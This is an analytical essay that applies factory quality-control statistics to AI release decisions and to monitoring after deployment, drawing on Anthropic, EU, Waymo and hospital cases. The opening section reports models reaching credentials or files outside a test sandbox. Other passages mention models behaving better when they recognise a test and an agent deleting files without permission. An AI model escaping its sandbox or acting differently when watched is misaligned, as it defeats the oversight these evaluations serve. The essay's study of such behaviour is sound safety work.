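Anthropic used a measured rate in its November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. One test put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment that they were not supposed to leave. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the new model as low.

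Those rates are equivalent to Cpk values of 0.62, 0.61 and 0.09. All three models would have failed a release threshold of 1.0, but Anthropic had no such threshold. In August, when Mythos 5 was one of the main models in its risk report, Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) as low. The rate then fell by a factor of more than 12, and the rating remained "low".

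In the August report, Anthropic bases the rating on a longer argument. It claims, for example, that severe misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from other kinds of misalignment. Test results support or weaken individual claims. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low instead of very low because incidents during cybersecurity tests had increased uncertainty, not because a measured rate had crossed a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the alignment section of the latest system card as a "delta", or change, from the earlier assessment.

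There are good reasons not to put a fixed limit on the 3.1%. Test designers choose scenarios that give a model both a motive and an opportunity to break the rules, and most ordinary tasks offer neither. To turn the figure into a production failure rate, we would need to know how often real tasks offer a similar opportunity. The table assumes that the model behaves as it did in the tests whenever a real task offers one.

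| Real tasks with a similar opportunity | Failures per million tasks | Equivalent Cpk |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 31,000 | 0.62 |
| 1 in 100 | 310 | 1.14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 3 | 1.51 |

The same test result could therefore fail a gate at 1.0 or pass it by a wide margin. The assumption about behaviour is also doubtful. Real sandboxes should be harder to escape than a weakened one, which would lower the production rate. But a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in production, and real tasks may offer opportunities that the tests did not cover.

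The rate is more useful for comparing models on the same test. A few dozen independent scenarios would usually be enough to distinguish 3.1% from 39%. A developer would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 3.1% and 3.3%. Mythos 5.2 is clearly better than Mythos 5 on this test, but its lead over Opus 5.5 is probably too small to be meaningful.

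METR's outside assessment of Mythos 5.2 also ended in a judgement. METR (2026) had access to an early version of the model and information supplied by Anthropic. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but said that it was uncertain. It based this judgement partly on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, and no sampling error can be calculated for either. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication, although METR approved the final text.

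### The European rules

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a statistical release criterion. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Before putting a system on the market, the provider must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose.

A rule such as "fewer than 0.135% unacceptable decisions, with 95% confidence" would have the form the article requires, and a provider could express it as an equivalent Cpk of 1.0. But the threshold has to suit the system's purpose, so a provider couldn't justify using 1.0 for every system just because it is a standard number. The article sets no threshold values or confidence level. One provider could compare a raw score with its threshold while another required the lower confidence bound to pass, and both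 could say that they had tested against a probabilistic threshold.

Breaching the EU AI Act's requirements has heavier consequences than missing a target in a company's own framework. A provider may not sell a high-risk system that doesn't comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. These duties were originally to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

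The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model can follow the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that it meets its obligations.

The code requires a company to define in advance how it will judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable. The company sets measurable tiers of risk based mainly on what a model can do, and may add estimates of the likelihood of harm. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. The company must not go ahead with development, release or use until the risk is acceptable.

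The company must also apply a safety margin, which resembles a guard band but covers more than sampling error. The margin must allow for the possibility that testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities, that those abilities will improve after the assessment, or that safeguards will work less well than expected. Running more tests of the same kind would not reduce these uncertainties. No formula gives the right margin, so the code leaves it to the company to justify one.

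### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the US Congress to make some of these practices compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside companies, a limit on how fast AI improves AI, and control over the pace of the whole field. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government might also be able to block training or releases.

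The clearest number in Amodei's plan is the 60 to 90 days a company would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, though Amodei says the wait may get longer. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if its security and safety work is not good enough by January.

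A waiting period is easy to verify and has no sampling error, but it doesn't measure the model. A dangerous system becomes available on day 15 just as a harmless one does, unless someone identifies the danger during the wait and has the power to act. The wait also covers a model's use in research, so it isn't a public release gate. Anthropic's separate pause on general releases of new frontier models is closer to one. According to Constantin, the pause will last until the company's classifiers for detecting misuse improve, a condition expressed in words rather than numbers.

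AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to serve itself, for example by making them too expensive for new competitors to follow. In October Sacks had objected to an earlier bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

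Sacks has a point about fixed limits on computing, because more companies will exceed them as computing gets cheaper, whether or not their models are near the frontier. Testing also costs a start-up more in proportion to its sales, because the number of failure-free tests needed for a given equivalent Cpk doesn't depend on how many customers the product has. But these are mainly arguments about which companies a law should cover, and they don't show that the covered companies need no assessment.

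According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks prefers product liability to government approval. Amodei wants both, and says in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. This matters especially for numerical thresholds, because a company that had passed an official one might otherwise have little reason to fix a fault it later discovered.

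In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) distrusts the companies for the opposite reason. Karpf agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, and asks whether an industry in such a race should be allowed to police itself. Both critics worry about who chooses the limit. Car-parts suppliers have less of this problem because their customers set the required index and can refuse the parts.

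### How Waymo approves a driving system

Waymo's approval process looks more like a factory's. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives guidelines for approving a new version of driving software, based on the company's experience. Reviewers assess the risk that would remain if the version went into service, and senior staff then decide whether to approve it.

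Automated driving software is assessed for release on several criteria instead of one overall score. These include how well it avoids collisions in staged conflicts, its predicted collision rate, its behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and its compliance with traffic rules. Other criteria cover the engineering of the whole system, including cybersecurity. As under the Production Part Approval Process (PPAP), a good result on one criterion doesn't make up for a bad result on another.

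The guidelines cover methods, so a company that adopts them must still choose its own limits. Favarò and colleagues also warn that the criteria depend on sound safety management and can't simply be copied. This makes the criteria harder for outsiders to audit than a published index.

Sampling error is a serious problem when estimating the rates of the rarest and worst collisions, because developers change their software too often to drive hundreds of millions of miles with each version. Much of the evidence has to come from simulation and earlier versions. A reviewer needs to know how many miles the simulator ran, how closely it matches real driving, and how much the new version differs from the earlier ones.

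### A release rule for business agents

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) describes the most explicit release gate, which is for AI agents that carry out business tasks. The process starts with a written contract for each important decision, listing what the agent must do, what it must never do, and when it must decline or ask a person. The team turns each rule into scenarios and each scenario into test cases. It runs every case three to five times, and a case passes only if every run passes (pass^k).

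Safety rules and rules about when to decline require a pass rate of 100%. The team sets its own required rate for ordinary quality rules, for example 95%. If a grader can't reach a verdict on a run, the run counts as a failure under a safety rule. Under a quality rule, the team leaves the run out and reports it separately. The team also limits how often the agent may decline unnecessarily, because an agent could otherwise pass every safety test by referring everything to a person.

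Song illustrates the gate with an agent that approves product reviews for publication. The figures are invented, and each case has five runs.

| Version | Ordinary reviews passed | Unclear or outdated policy, passed | Unnecessary referrals | Reviews with personal data wrongly approved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release 42 | 114 of 120 | 38 of 40 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Current version |
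| Candidate 43 | 119 of 120 | 38 of 40 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | Blocked |
| Candidate 44 | 118 of 120 | 39 of 40 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Goes on to final tests |

Candidate 43 is better overall but publishes three customers' personal data, so the gate blocks it. Song gives its overall pass rate as 93.5%, up from 91%, but the counts add up to 95.5%. The higher figure strengthens the example, because the faulty version would have looked even better under a gate based on the overall rate.

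Meeting a 100% pass requirement on a small test set can be weaker evidence of reliability than a Cpk of 1.0. If all 20 personal-data cases pass, the true failure rate for such cases could still be as high as 13.9%, with 95% confidence, which is equivalent to a Cpk of 0.36. Even if we treat the five runs of each case as independent, 100 clean runs only support a Cpk of 0.63. Song notes that quality thresholds are only a rough guide in small test sets, but calls the safety thresholds absolute. The safety thresholds can be applied as absolute rules for blocking a release, but meeting them does not prove that failures are rare.

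The quality threshold, which requires 95% of cases to pass all five runs, corresponds to a low Cpk. If runs fail independently, each run can fail about 1% of the time, which is equivalent to a Cpk of 0.77. If the same 5% of cases fail on every run, the equivalent Cpk is 0.55.

For the final tests, the team compares the new version with the current one on the same protected cases, using McNemar's test. This ignores the cases where both versions get the same result and looks only at those that changed:

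χ² = (|cases fixed − cases broken| − 1)² / (cases fixed + cases broken)

In McNemar's test, a new version that fixes 14 cases and breaks one scores (13 − 1)² / 15 = 9.6. A score above 3.84 would be unusual if the two versions were equally good, so the new version is probably better. The test accounts for sampling error, but it only shows whether a version has improved, and an improved version may still not be good enough to release.

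The gate also gets stricter over time because every failure found in use becomes a permanent test case, and the team cannot drop a case to get a release through. Suppose the safety set grows to 2,000 cases with five runs each, and the agent fails on average once in 10,000 runs, an equivalent Cpk of 1.24. It would have a 37% chance of passing. Unless the agent keeps improving, the team will be tempted to rerun the tests until they pass.

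Several of the rules address problems familiar from manufacturing. If a model supplier forces a version change, the team must test again, as under PPAP. Software that tunes the agent may not change the criteria the agent must meet, since that would be like widening a tolerance. Song hasn't tested the full method on a named model, so nobody knows how often this gate would stop bad agents or good ones.

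*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades an agent release from 0 to 7 on how well its developers have engineered it, and no release can score above 2 without evidence from actual runs. Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents, using AI models as judges. When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but when they saw a different selection of evidence, only 11 of 22 did. Naik and colleagues say they have not yet calibrated the scheme. If a company made a minimum level a condition of release now, its decisions would depend heavily on which evidence was selected for the judges.

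### Stating an acceptable probability of harm

The table compares the main gates with a car-parts supplier's capability study.

| Gate | What people measure | Limit | Allowance for sampling error | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestolite's capability study | Spread of a dimension in a trial run | Index of 1.67 | A higher index than in later production | Rejection and a new submission |
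| Anthropic's policy | Dangerous capabilities | Mostly in words | Judgement | More precautions, possibly a delay |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Metrics the provider chooses | Set by the provider beforehand | Not specified | No lawful sale |
| EU code of practice | Tiers of systemic risk | Set by the company beforehand | Part of a wider safety margin | No going ahead until the risk is acceptable |
| Waymo's guidelines | Several kinds of driving risk | Set by the company | Depends on the criterion | No approval |
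| Song's gate | Test cases passed on every run | 100% for safety, such as 95% for quality | Only when comparing versions | Blocked release |

None of these criteria limits the probability of a serious accident or attack. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, consider whether developers should set such a limit. Their example is a rule that a model must not raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They call this a risk threshold, and distinguish it from a capability threshold, which only describes what a model can do.

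Their main argument for risk thresholds is that a capability matters only because of the harm it may lead to. A model that can explain how to make a weapon is less dangerous if few people can get the materials, but a capability threshold doesn't account for that. A stated probability would also let people compare different dangers on one scale and see how much risk a company is accepting on their behalf. Other industries already use such limits, as with the one-in-a-billion limit for flight systems.

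Against this, nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably for AI. Suppose 100 capable groups a year try to use a model for an attack, 1% of them get past its safeguards, and the model's help then raises their chance of success by one percentage point. The expected number of additional attacks is:

100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 per year

If each of the three figures could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.0004 to 0.27. A limit of one additional attack in 100 years, or 0.01 a year, would be in the middle of that range, so a company could pass or fail by choosing slightly different assumptions. Testing can improve the second figure and perhaps the third, but it reveals almost nothing about how many groups will try.

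Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to derive capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. If risk estimates become more reliable, they think risk thresholds should guide decisions more directly. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the acceptable level of risk.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each company state how much risk it will tolerate and then translate this into pairs of measurable conditions. If a model's score on a test of dangerous ability reaches one level, its safeguards must reach another. The safeguard condition could be a failure rate with a confidence bound, which a process capability study can handle. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet and colleagues, 2025) proposes that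 developers estimate the risks and regulators compare the estimates with limits that society has set in advance.

By contrast, Anthropic's policy now calls for a strong argument for safety and gives few details of the tests, because the company doesn't think it can choose the right ones in advance. That is a fair reason not to invent a probability of catastrophe, but a weaker one for having no pass mark for what testers can measure, such as how often a safeguard lets a dangerous request through.

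## Can control charts after release catch what the gate missed?

Car-parts suppliers keep measuring a part after its approval, because customers such as Prestolite also set a minimum Ppk for ongoing production. A control plan specifies what to measure, how often, and what staff should do if a control chart signals a possible problem, such as stopping the line or checking every part made since the last good sample.

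AI developers can borrow all of this. Charting should be easier for them, because software can record every output, while a factory has to take parts off the line. Plans for responding to a signal are less developed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports views gathered at three workshops for NIST, the US standards agency. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, asked for thresholds that would trigger a review, and did not know what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly.

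### A chart for failure rates

For pass/fail results, an engineer can plot the number of failures each day. If the system normally fails at a rate p and graders check n outputs a day, the limits are:

Control limits = np ± 3 × √(np(1 − p))

Suppose the failure rate p is 0.135%, equivalent to a Cpk of 1.0, and the number of outputs graded each day, n, is 10,000. The system then averages 13.5 failures a day with a standard deviation of 3.67, so the three-sigma control limits are about 2.5 and 24.5. A day with 25 or more failures is a signal, which a stable system would produce by chance about once in 310 days. If the failure rate doubled, the chart would signal on roughly two days in three. A day with two or fewer failures is also a signal, and may mean that the system has improved or that the grader has stopped working.

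The chart is nearly useless for very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million outputs would appear among the graded outputs about once in 1,000 days, and it would add only one to a daily count that already varies by several. But a service with a billion requests a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

Grading 10,000 outputs by hand, at a minute each, would take about 21 people working eight-hour days. With 200 outputs a day, the average is 0.27 failures and the upper limit is 1.8, so two failures would trigger an alarm, which would happen by chance about once a month. The statistical guide *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)* describes how to choose the limit from the probability of exceeding it instead. Requiring three failures cuts false alarms to about one a year, but detecting a doubled failure rate would then take about eight weeks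 on average.

A chart without signals doesn't show that performance is acceptable, so the developer also needs to compare the failure rate with the release threshold. A month of grading gives 300,000 results, enough to estimate a rate of 0.135% to within about 0.013 percentage points if the results are independent. This monthly estimate is the closest equivalent to the ongoing Ppk that a car-parts supplier reports.

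### Small increases and rare failures

A daily chart ignores everything that happened before today, so it is slow to detect a small, lasting increase. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence over time. For the same system, the engineer could use:

Today's total = yesterday's total + today's failures − 15, or zero if the result is negative

The 15 is about halfway between the normal average of 13.5 and the 16.9 that would follow a 25% increase. While the system is stable, the total keeps falling back to zero. Suppose the chart signals when the total reaches 19. Five days with 18, 20, 17, 21 and 19 failures would give totals of 3, 8, 10, 16 and 20. The chart would signal on the fifth day, although no single day came close to 25 failures. The table gives the approximate average wait for a signal.

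| Change in the failure rate | Daily chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 310 days | 340 days |
| Up 25% | 26 days | 10 days |
| Up 50% | 6 days | 4 days |
| Doubled | 1.5 days | 2 days |

The daily chart is slightly faster for large changes, so it makes sense to run both.

For rarer failures, an engineer can chart the number of graded outputs between one failure and the next. Suppose a serious failure normally occurs once in a million outputs. A gap shorter than about 1,350 outputs would then be as unusual as a point above the upper limit of a normal control chart. But if the failure became ten times as common, only about 1.3% of gaps would be that short. Charting the total of four gaps works much better. This total normally averages four million outputs, and the equivalent limit is about 465,000. After a tenfold increase in failures, the total would fall below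 this limit about two times in three.

This is a large gain, but measuring four gaps still requires five failures. At 10,000 graded outputs a day, those failures would take about 50 days to appear, even at the higher rate.

### Control charts in hospitals

Some of the best evidence from systems in use comes from medicine. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposed control charts for clinical AI, and a Dutch hospital has since tried them on software that outlines organs on scans before radiotherapy. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (Van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) charted 3,093 of these outlines over six months, using four measures of how much each differed from the version a doctor finally approved.

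The chart flagged a shift when nine results in a row fell on the same side of the target. For the humerus, the upper arm bone, it flagged no shifts under the old version of the software and four after an upgrade, when the moving average also went outside its limits. Staff noticed the same decline in their daily work, which supports the chart's result but also means the hospital would probably have found this fault without it. Van Acht and colleagues did not measure how many faults the charts miss.

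They set the limits from live data because staff tended to correct the outlines less in daily practice than during approval. Staff may have taken extra care when they knew they were testing the software. An AI developer may also need a few weeks of live data before it can set useful control limits.

Very simple charts can help too. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) tracked how often each of 17 in-house imaging algorithms ran at the Mayo Clinic. Two dropped to zero runs a week. One stopped because staff had renamed a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the algorithm. The other stopped because a change in the computer systems had broken the connection. No accuracy test would have found either fault, because there were no outputs to grade.

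A model's inputs can change without making its results worse. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* used control charts to track, over about 3,000 emergency visits, a tool that predicts blood-culture results. The share of patients admitted to hospital drifted outside its control limits, but the tool's accuracy stayed within its own. A developer who retrained the model after every such signal would often be retraining one that still worked.

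The evidence outside these cases is thin. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Only nine tested it in live use, and 45 gave no formal evaluation. The lack of evaluation was especially clear for generative AI, where much of the evidence is vendors' claims.

### When the right answer arrives late

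A hospital may not learn for years whether an AI system missed a cancer, whereas a machinist can measure a shaft within seconds. Because of this delay, *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* concludes that ordinary control charts are unsuitable for monitoring such a system. It proposes instead comparing the distribution of the system's results with a known reference distribution.

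*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) also monitored AI without knowing the right answers, in a simulation with past chest X-rays. It used patients' age and sex to estimate how often the AI should report each type of finding. A cumulative-sum chart then collected evidence that the odds of a positive report had doubled or halved. Most findings were stable for both commercial products tested.

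Such a chart detects changes in what the AI reports, which may not reflect changes in accuracy. If a product began missing ten real tumours a month and reporting ten false ones, its total would stay the same. Conversely, an outbreak of pneumonia could trigger an alarm even though the product was working correctly.

A better check is to have people grade a random sample. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests having radiologists re-read some of the X-rays that an AI system has cleared without human review. It describes incident reports as insufficient because people rarely file them for medical devices. Incident reports are also insufficient for a chatbot whose wrong answers sound plausible.

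An automated grader gives quick results but can hide a real change. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.3% of good outputs. That adds 30 false failures to the 13.5 real ones each day and raises the chart's upper limit to about 63. If the real failure rate then doubled, the chart would signal on only about one day in five, compared with two in three without the false failures. Switching to a stricter grader could also make the chart jump even if the system had not changed.

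### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes such a problem, in which three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One fault, which began on 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change made the fault far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

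The second fault, from 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from an attempt to improve how the system picks each word. Anthropic removed an old workaround it thought was no longer needed, and this exposed a compiler fault that could make the system exclude the most likely word. The same request could work once and fail the next time.

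Before such changes, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked some outputs by hand, and tried the change on a small group first. Its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could still pass a task. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Symptoms differed between hardware platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't open its investigation until late in the month.

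A control chart might have revealed the change sooner. Suppose the model normally failed 0.135% of the time, and one in ten of the misrouted requests got an answer that a grader would reject. With 10,000 graded outputs a day, failures would rise from 13.5 to about 21.5 while 0.8% of requests were affected, and the daily chart would signal about one day in four. Once 16% of requests were affected, there would be about 173 failures a day, and the increase would be obvious without a chart. The first stage lasted more than three weeks, so a chart could have signalled well before it ended, but only if the grader could detect the worse answers. Anthropic's evaluations at the time apparently could not detect them.

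Charting each type of server separately, as a factory does with its machines, would have helped more, because a fault affecting 0.8% of all requests may affect a large share of those on one group of servers. This fault also affected some users far more than others, because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

A signal on a control chart does not identify the cause of the problem. Anthropic noticed a jump in complaints on 29 August but did not immediately connect it with that day's load-balancing change. Naveed and colleagues found that locating the cause was the most frequently reported difficulty in monitoring. Marking every system change on the chart would make the cause easier to find. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality checks continuously on the servers that customers use.

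### False alarms and related outputs

SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts* explains that the basic chart for failure counts assumes every item in a sample has the same chance of failing. AI systems often violate this assumption. If customers ask harder questions on Mondays, a chart could signal every Monday even if the system hasn't changed. The developer can compare Mondays with earlier Mondays, or chart each kind of question separately.

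Related outputs also cause false alarms. Suppose several graded answers come from the same conversation, and this doubles the variance of the daily count (a design effect of 2). The limit of 24.5 would then produce a false alarm about once a month instead of once in ten months. Staff who investigate every month and find nothing may start to ignore the alarms. To avoid this, the developer can grade only one answer per conversation or set the limits from the variation observed between ordinary days.

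More charts produce more false alarms. Luis and colleagues set each chart's limit so that a stable product would have about a 5% chance of triggering a signal during the study. Forty such charts would produce two false alarms on average. Luis and colleagues found four signals in total and did not adjust for the number of charts, so they warn that some of the signals may be due to chance.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats the stream of conversations as one dependent process, in which earlier answers affect what users ask next. A developer would calculate a score from each interaction, work out how that score normally behaves, and raise an alarm when the accumulated evidence crosses a limit. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection. This approach suits language models better than assuming independent answers, but the paper includes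 no experiments, so it is unclear how well it works in practice.

Choosing the baseline is also difficult. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found in simulations of groups of AI agents that fixed limits flagged legitimate learning, while limits that kept adapting missed an agent that gradually became harmful. Adaptive limits are therefore safer alongside a fixed maximum failure rate.

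### Checking finished work in batches

When an agent's work isn't needed immediately, people can check it before anyone uses it. Factories do this with acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a random sample from a batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects.

Suppose an agent enters 5,000 invoices overnight. In the morning, a clerk checks 200 of them and accepts the batch if at most two are wrong.

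| Wrong invoices in the batch | Chance of accepting it |
|---|---|
| 25 (0.5%) | about 92% |
| 50 (1%) | about 68% |
| 100 (2%) | about 23% |
| 150 (3%) | about 6% |

If the batch fails, the clerk can check all 5,000 invoices or have the agent redo them after someone fixes the fault. Sampling works even if the errors are related, as when the agent misreads every invoice from one supplier, because a random sample represents the batch however the errors arose. But the software must choose the sample at random after the agent has finished, because checking only the first 200 invoices could miss a fault that began later.

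Acceptance sampling protects well against batches with many errors but poorly against a single disastrous error. If one of the 5,000 invoices would pay a million dollars to the wrong account, the clerk has a 4% chance of seeing it. A rule that sends every payment above $10,000 to a person would be much more effective. Sampling also can't help with an agent that sends emails or deletes files as it works.

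### Which changes need a new approval

In a factory, a change of tooling can invalidate an approval even if the drawing stays the same. An AI system can change just as much without retraining. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three such changes to its coding products, two of them in March. First, the company lowered the default reasoning effort to reduce delays, and users found the product less intelligent. Later that month, a fault in a cost-saving feature made Claude lose track of its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

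In April, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. After complaints, the company removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after release. A developer would need about 2,900 independent tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a similar drop, from 80% to 77%.

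Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes these standing instructions. For changes that might make the product less intelligent, it adds a waiting period and a gradual rollout. In medicine, *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) similarly recommends assessing the impact of changes to scanners, software, models or working practices and, where warranted, validating the system again before it goes back into use. It also recommends that each update have a named approver and a plan for reversing it.

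Repeating every test after every change would be too slow for most developers, so the amount of testing should depend on what the change can affect. A reasonable division would be:

| Change | Testing before general use |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model, including one that a supplier replaces | Full approval |
| Standing instructions, reasoning effort or sampling settings | All quality and safety tests, compared with the current version |
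| New tool, or permission to act without asking | Full safety tests, plus tests of every task that can use it |
| Server software, hardware or routing | The same inputs on the old and new setups, then checks on live servers |
| New grader | Both graders on the same outputs, then new control limits |
| New kind of user or task | Separate tests for that context |

The last row covers changes the developer may not have made. Customers can start using a chatbot for medical advice without telling anyone, so a chart of what people ask can show when the original approval no longer covers the system's use. An unexplained signal on a failure chart should also reopen the approval. Xie similarly suggests that after such a signal, developers may have to suspend and rebuild earlier guarantees about the system's reliability.

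After an approved change, the chart needs new control limits. If each update makes the system slightly worse and the engineer resets the limits every time, the chart may never signal. Keeping the original release threshold on the chart prevents this, because repeated small declines will eventually cross it.

### Harms that can wait for a signal

A failure chart responds only after failures have happened. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and its failure rate doubles from 0.135% to 0.27%, causing 1,350 additional failures a day. If graders checked 10,000 outputs a day without delay, the daily chart would signal after about 2,000 additional failures, on average. If they learned the right answers 30 days late, it would signal after about 42,500.

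For clumsy summaries or slow replies, 2,000 additional failures may be acceptable before a control chart reveals a fault, particularly if the company can correct them or compensate the users. Control charts can also work for billing errors if somebody finds the errors before the money is gone. They are a poor safeguard when one failure can kill someone, release private data or destroy the only copy of a company's records, because the harm could already be done when the first failure appears on the chart.

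Developers can sometimes chart a warning sign instead. If software blocks an agent whenever it tries to delete files without permission, the number of blocked attempts may rise before one succeeds. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, so that a small change leads to an investigation and a dangerous one to suspension. But this count includes only attempts the software recognises, so it would not rise if an agent found an unguarded way to delete files. For irreversible harm, developers therefore have to restrict what the system can do, or require a person's approval, before the first failure.
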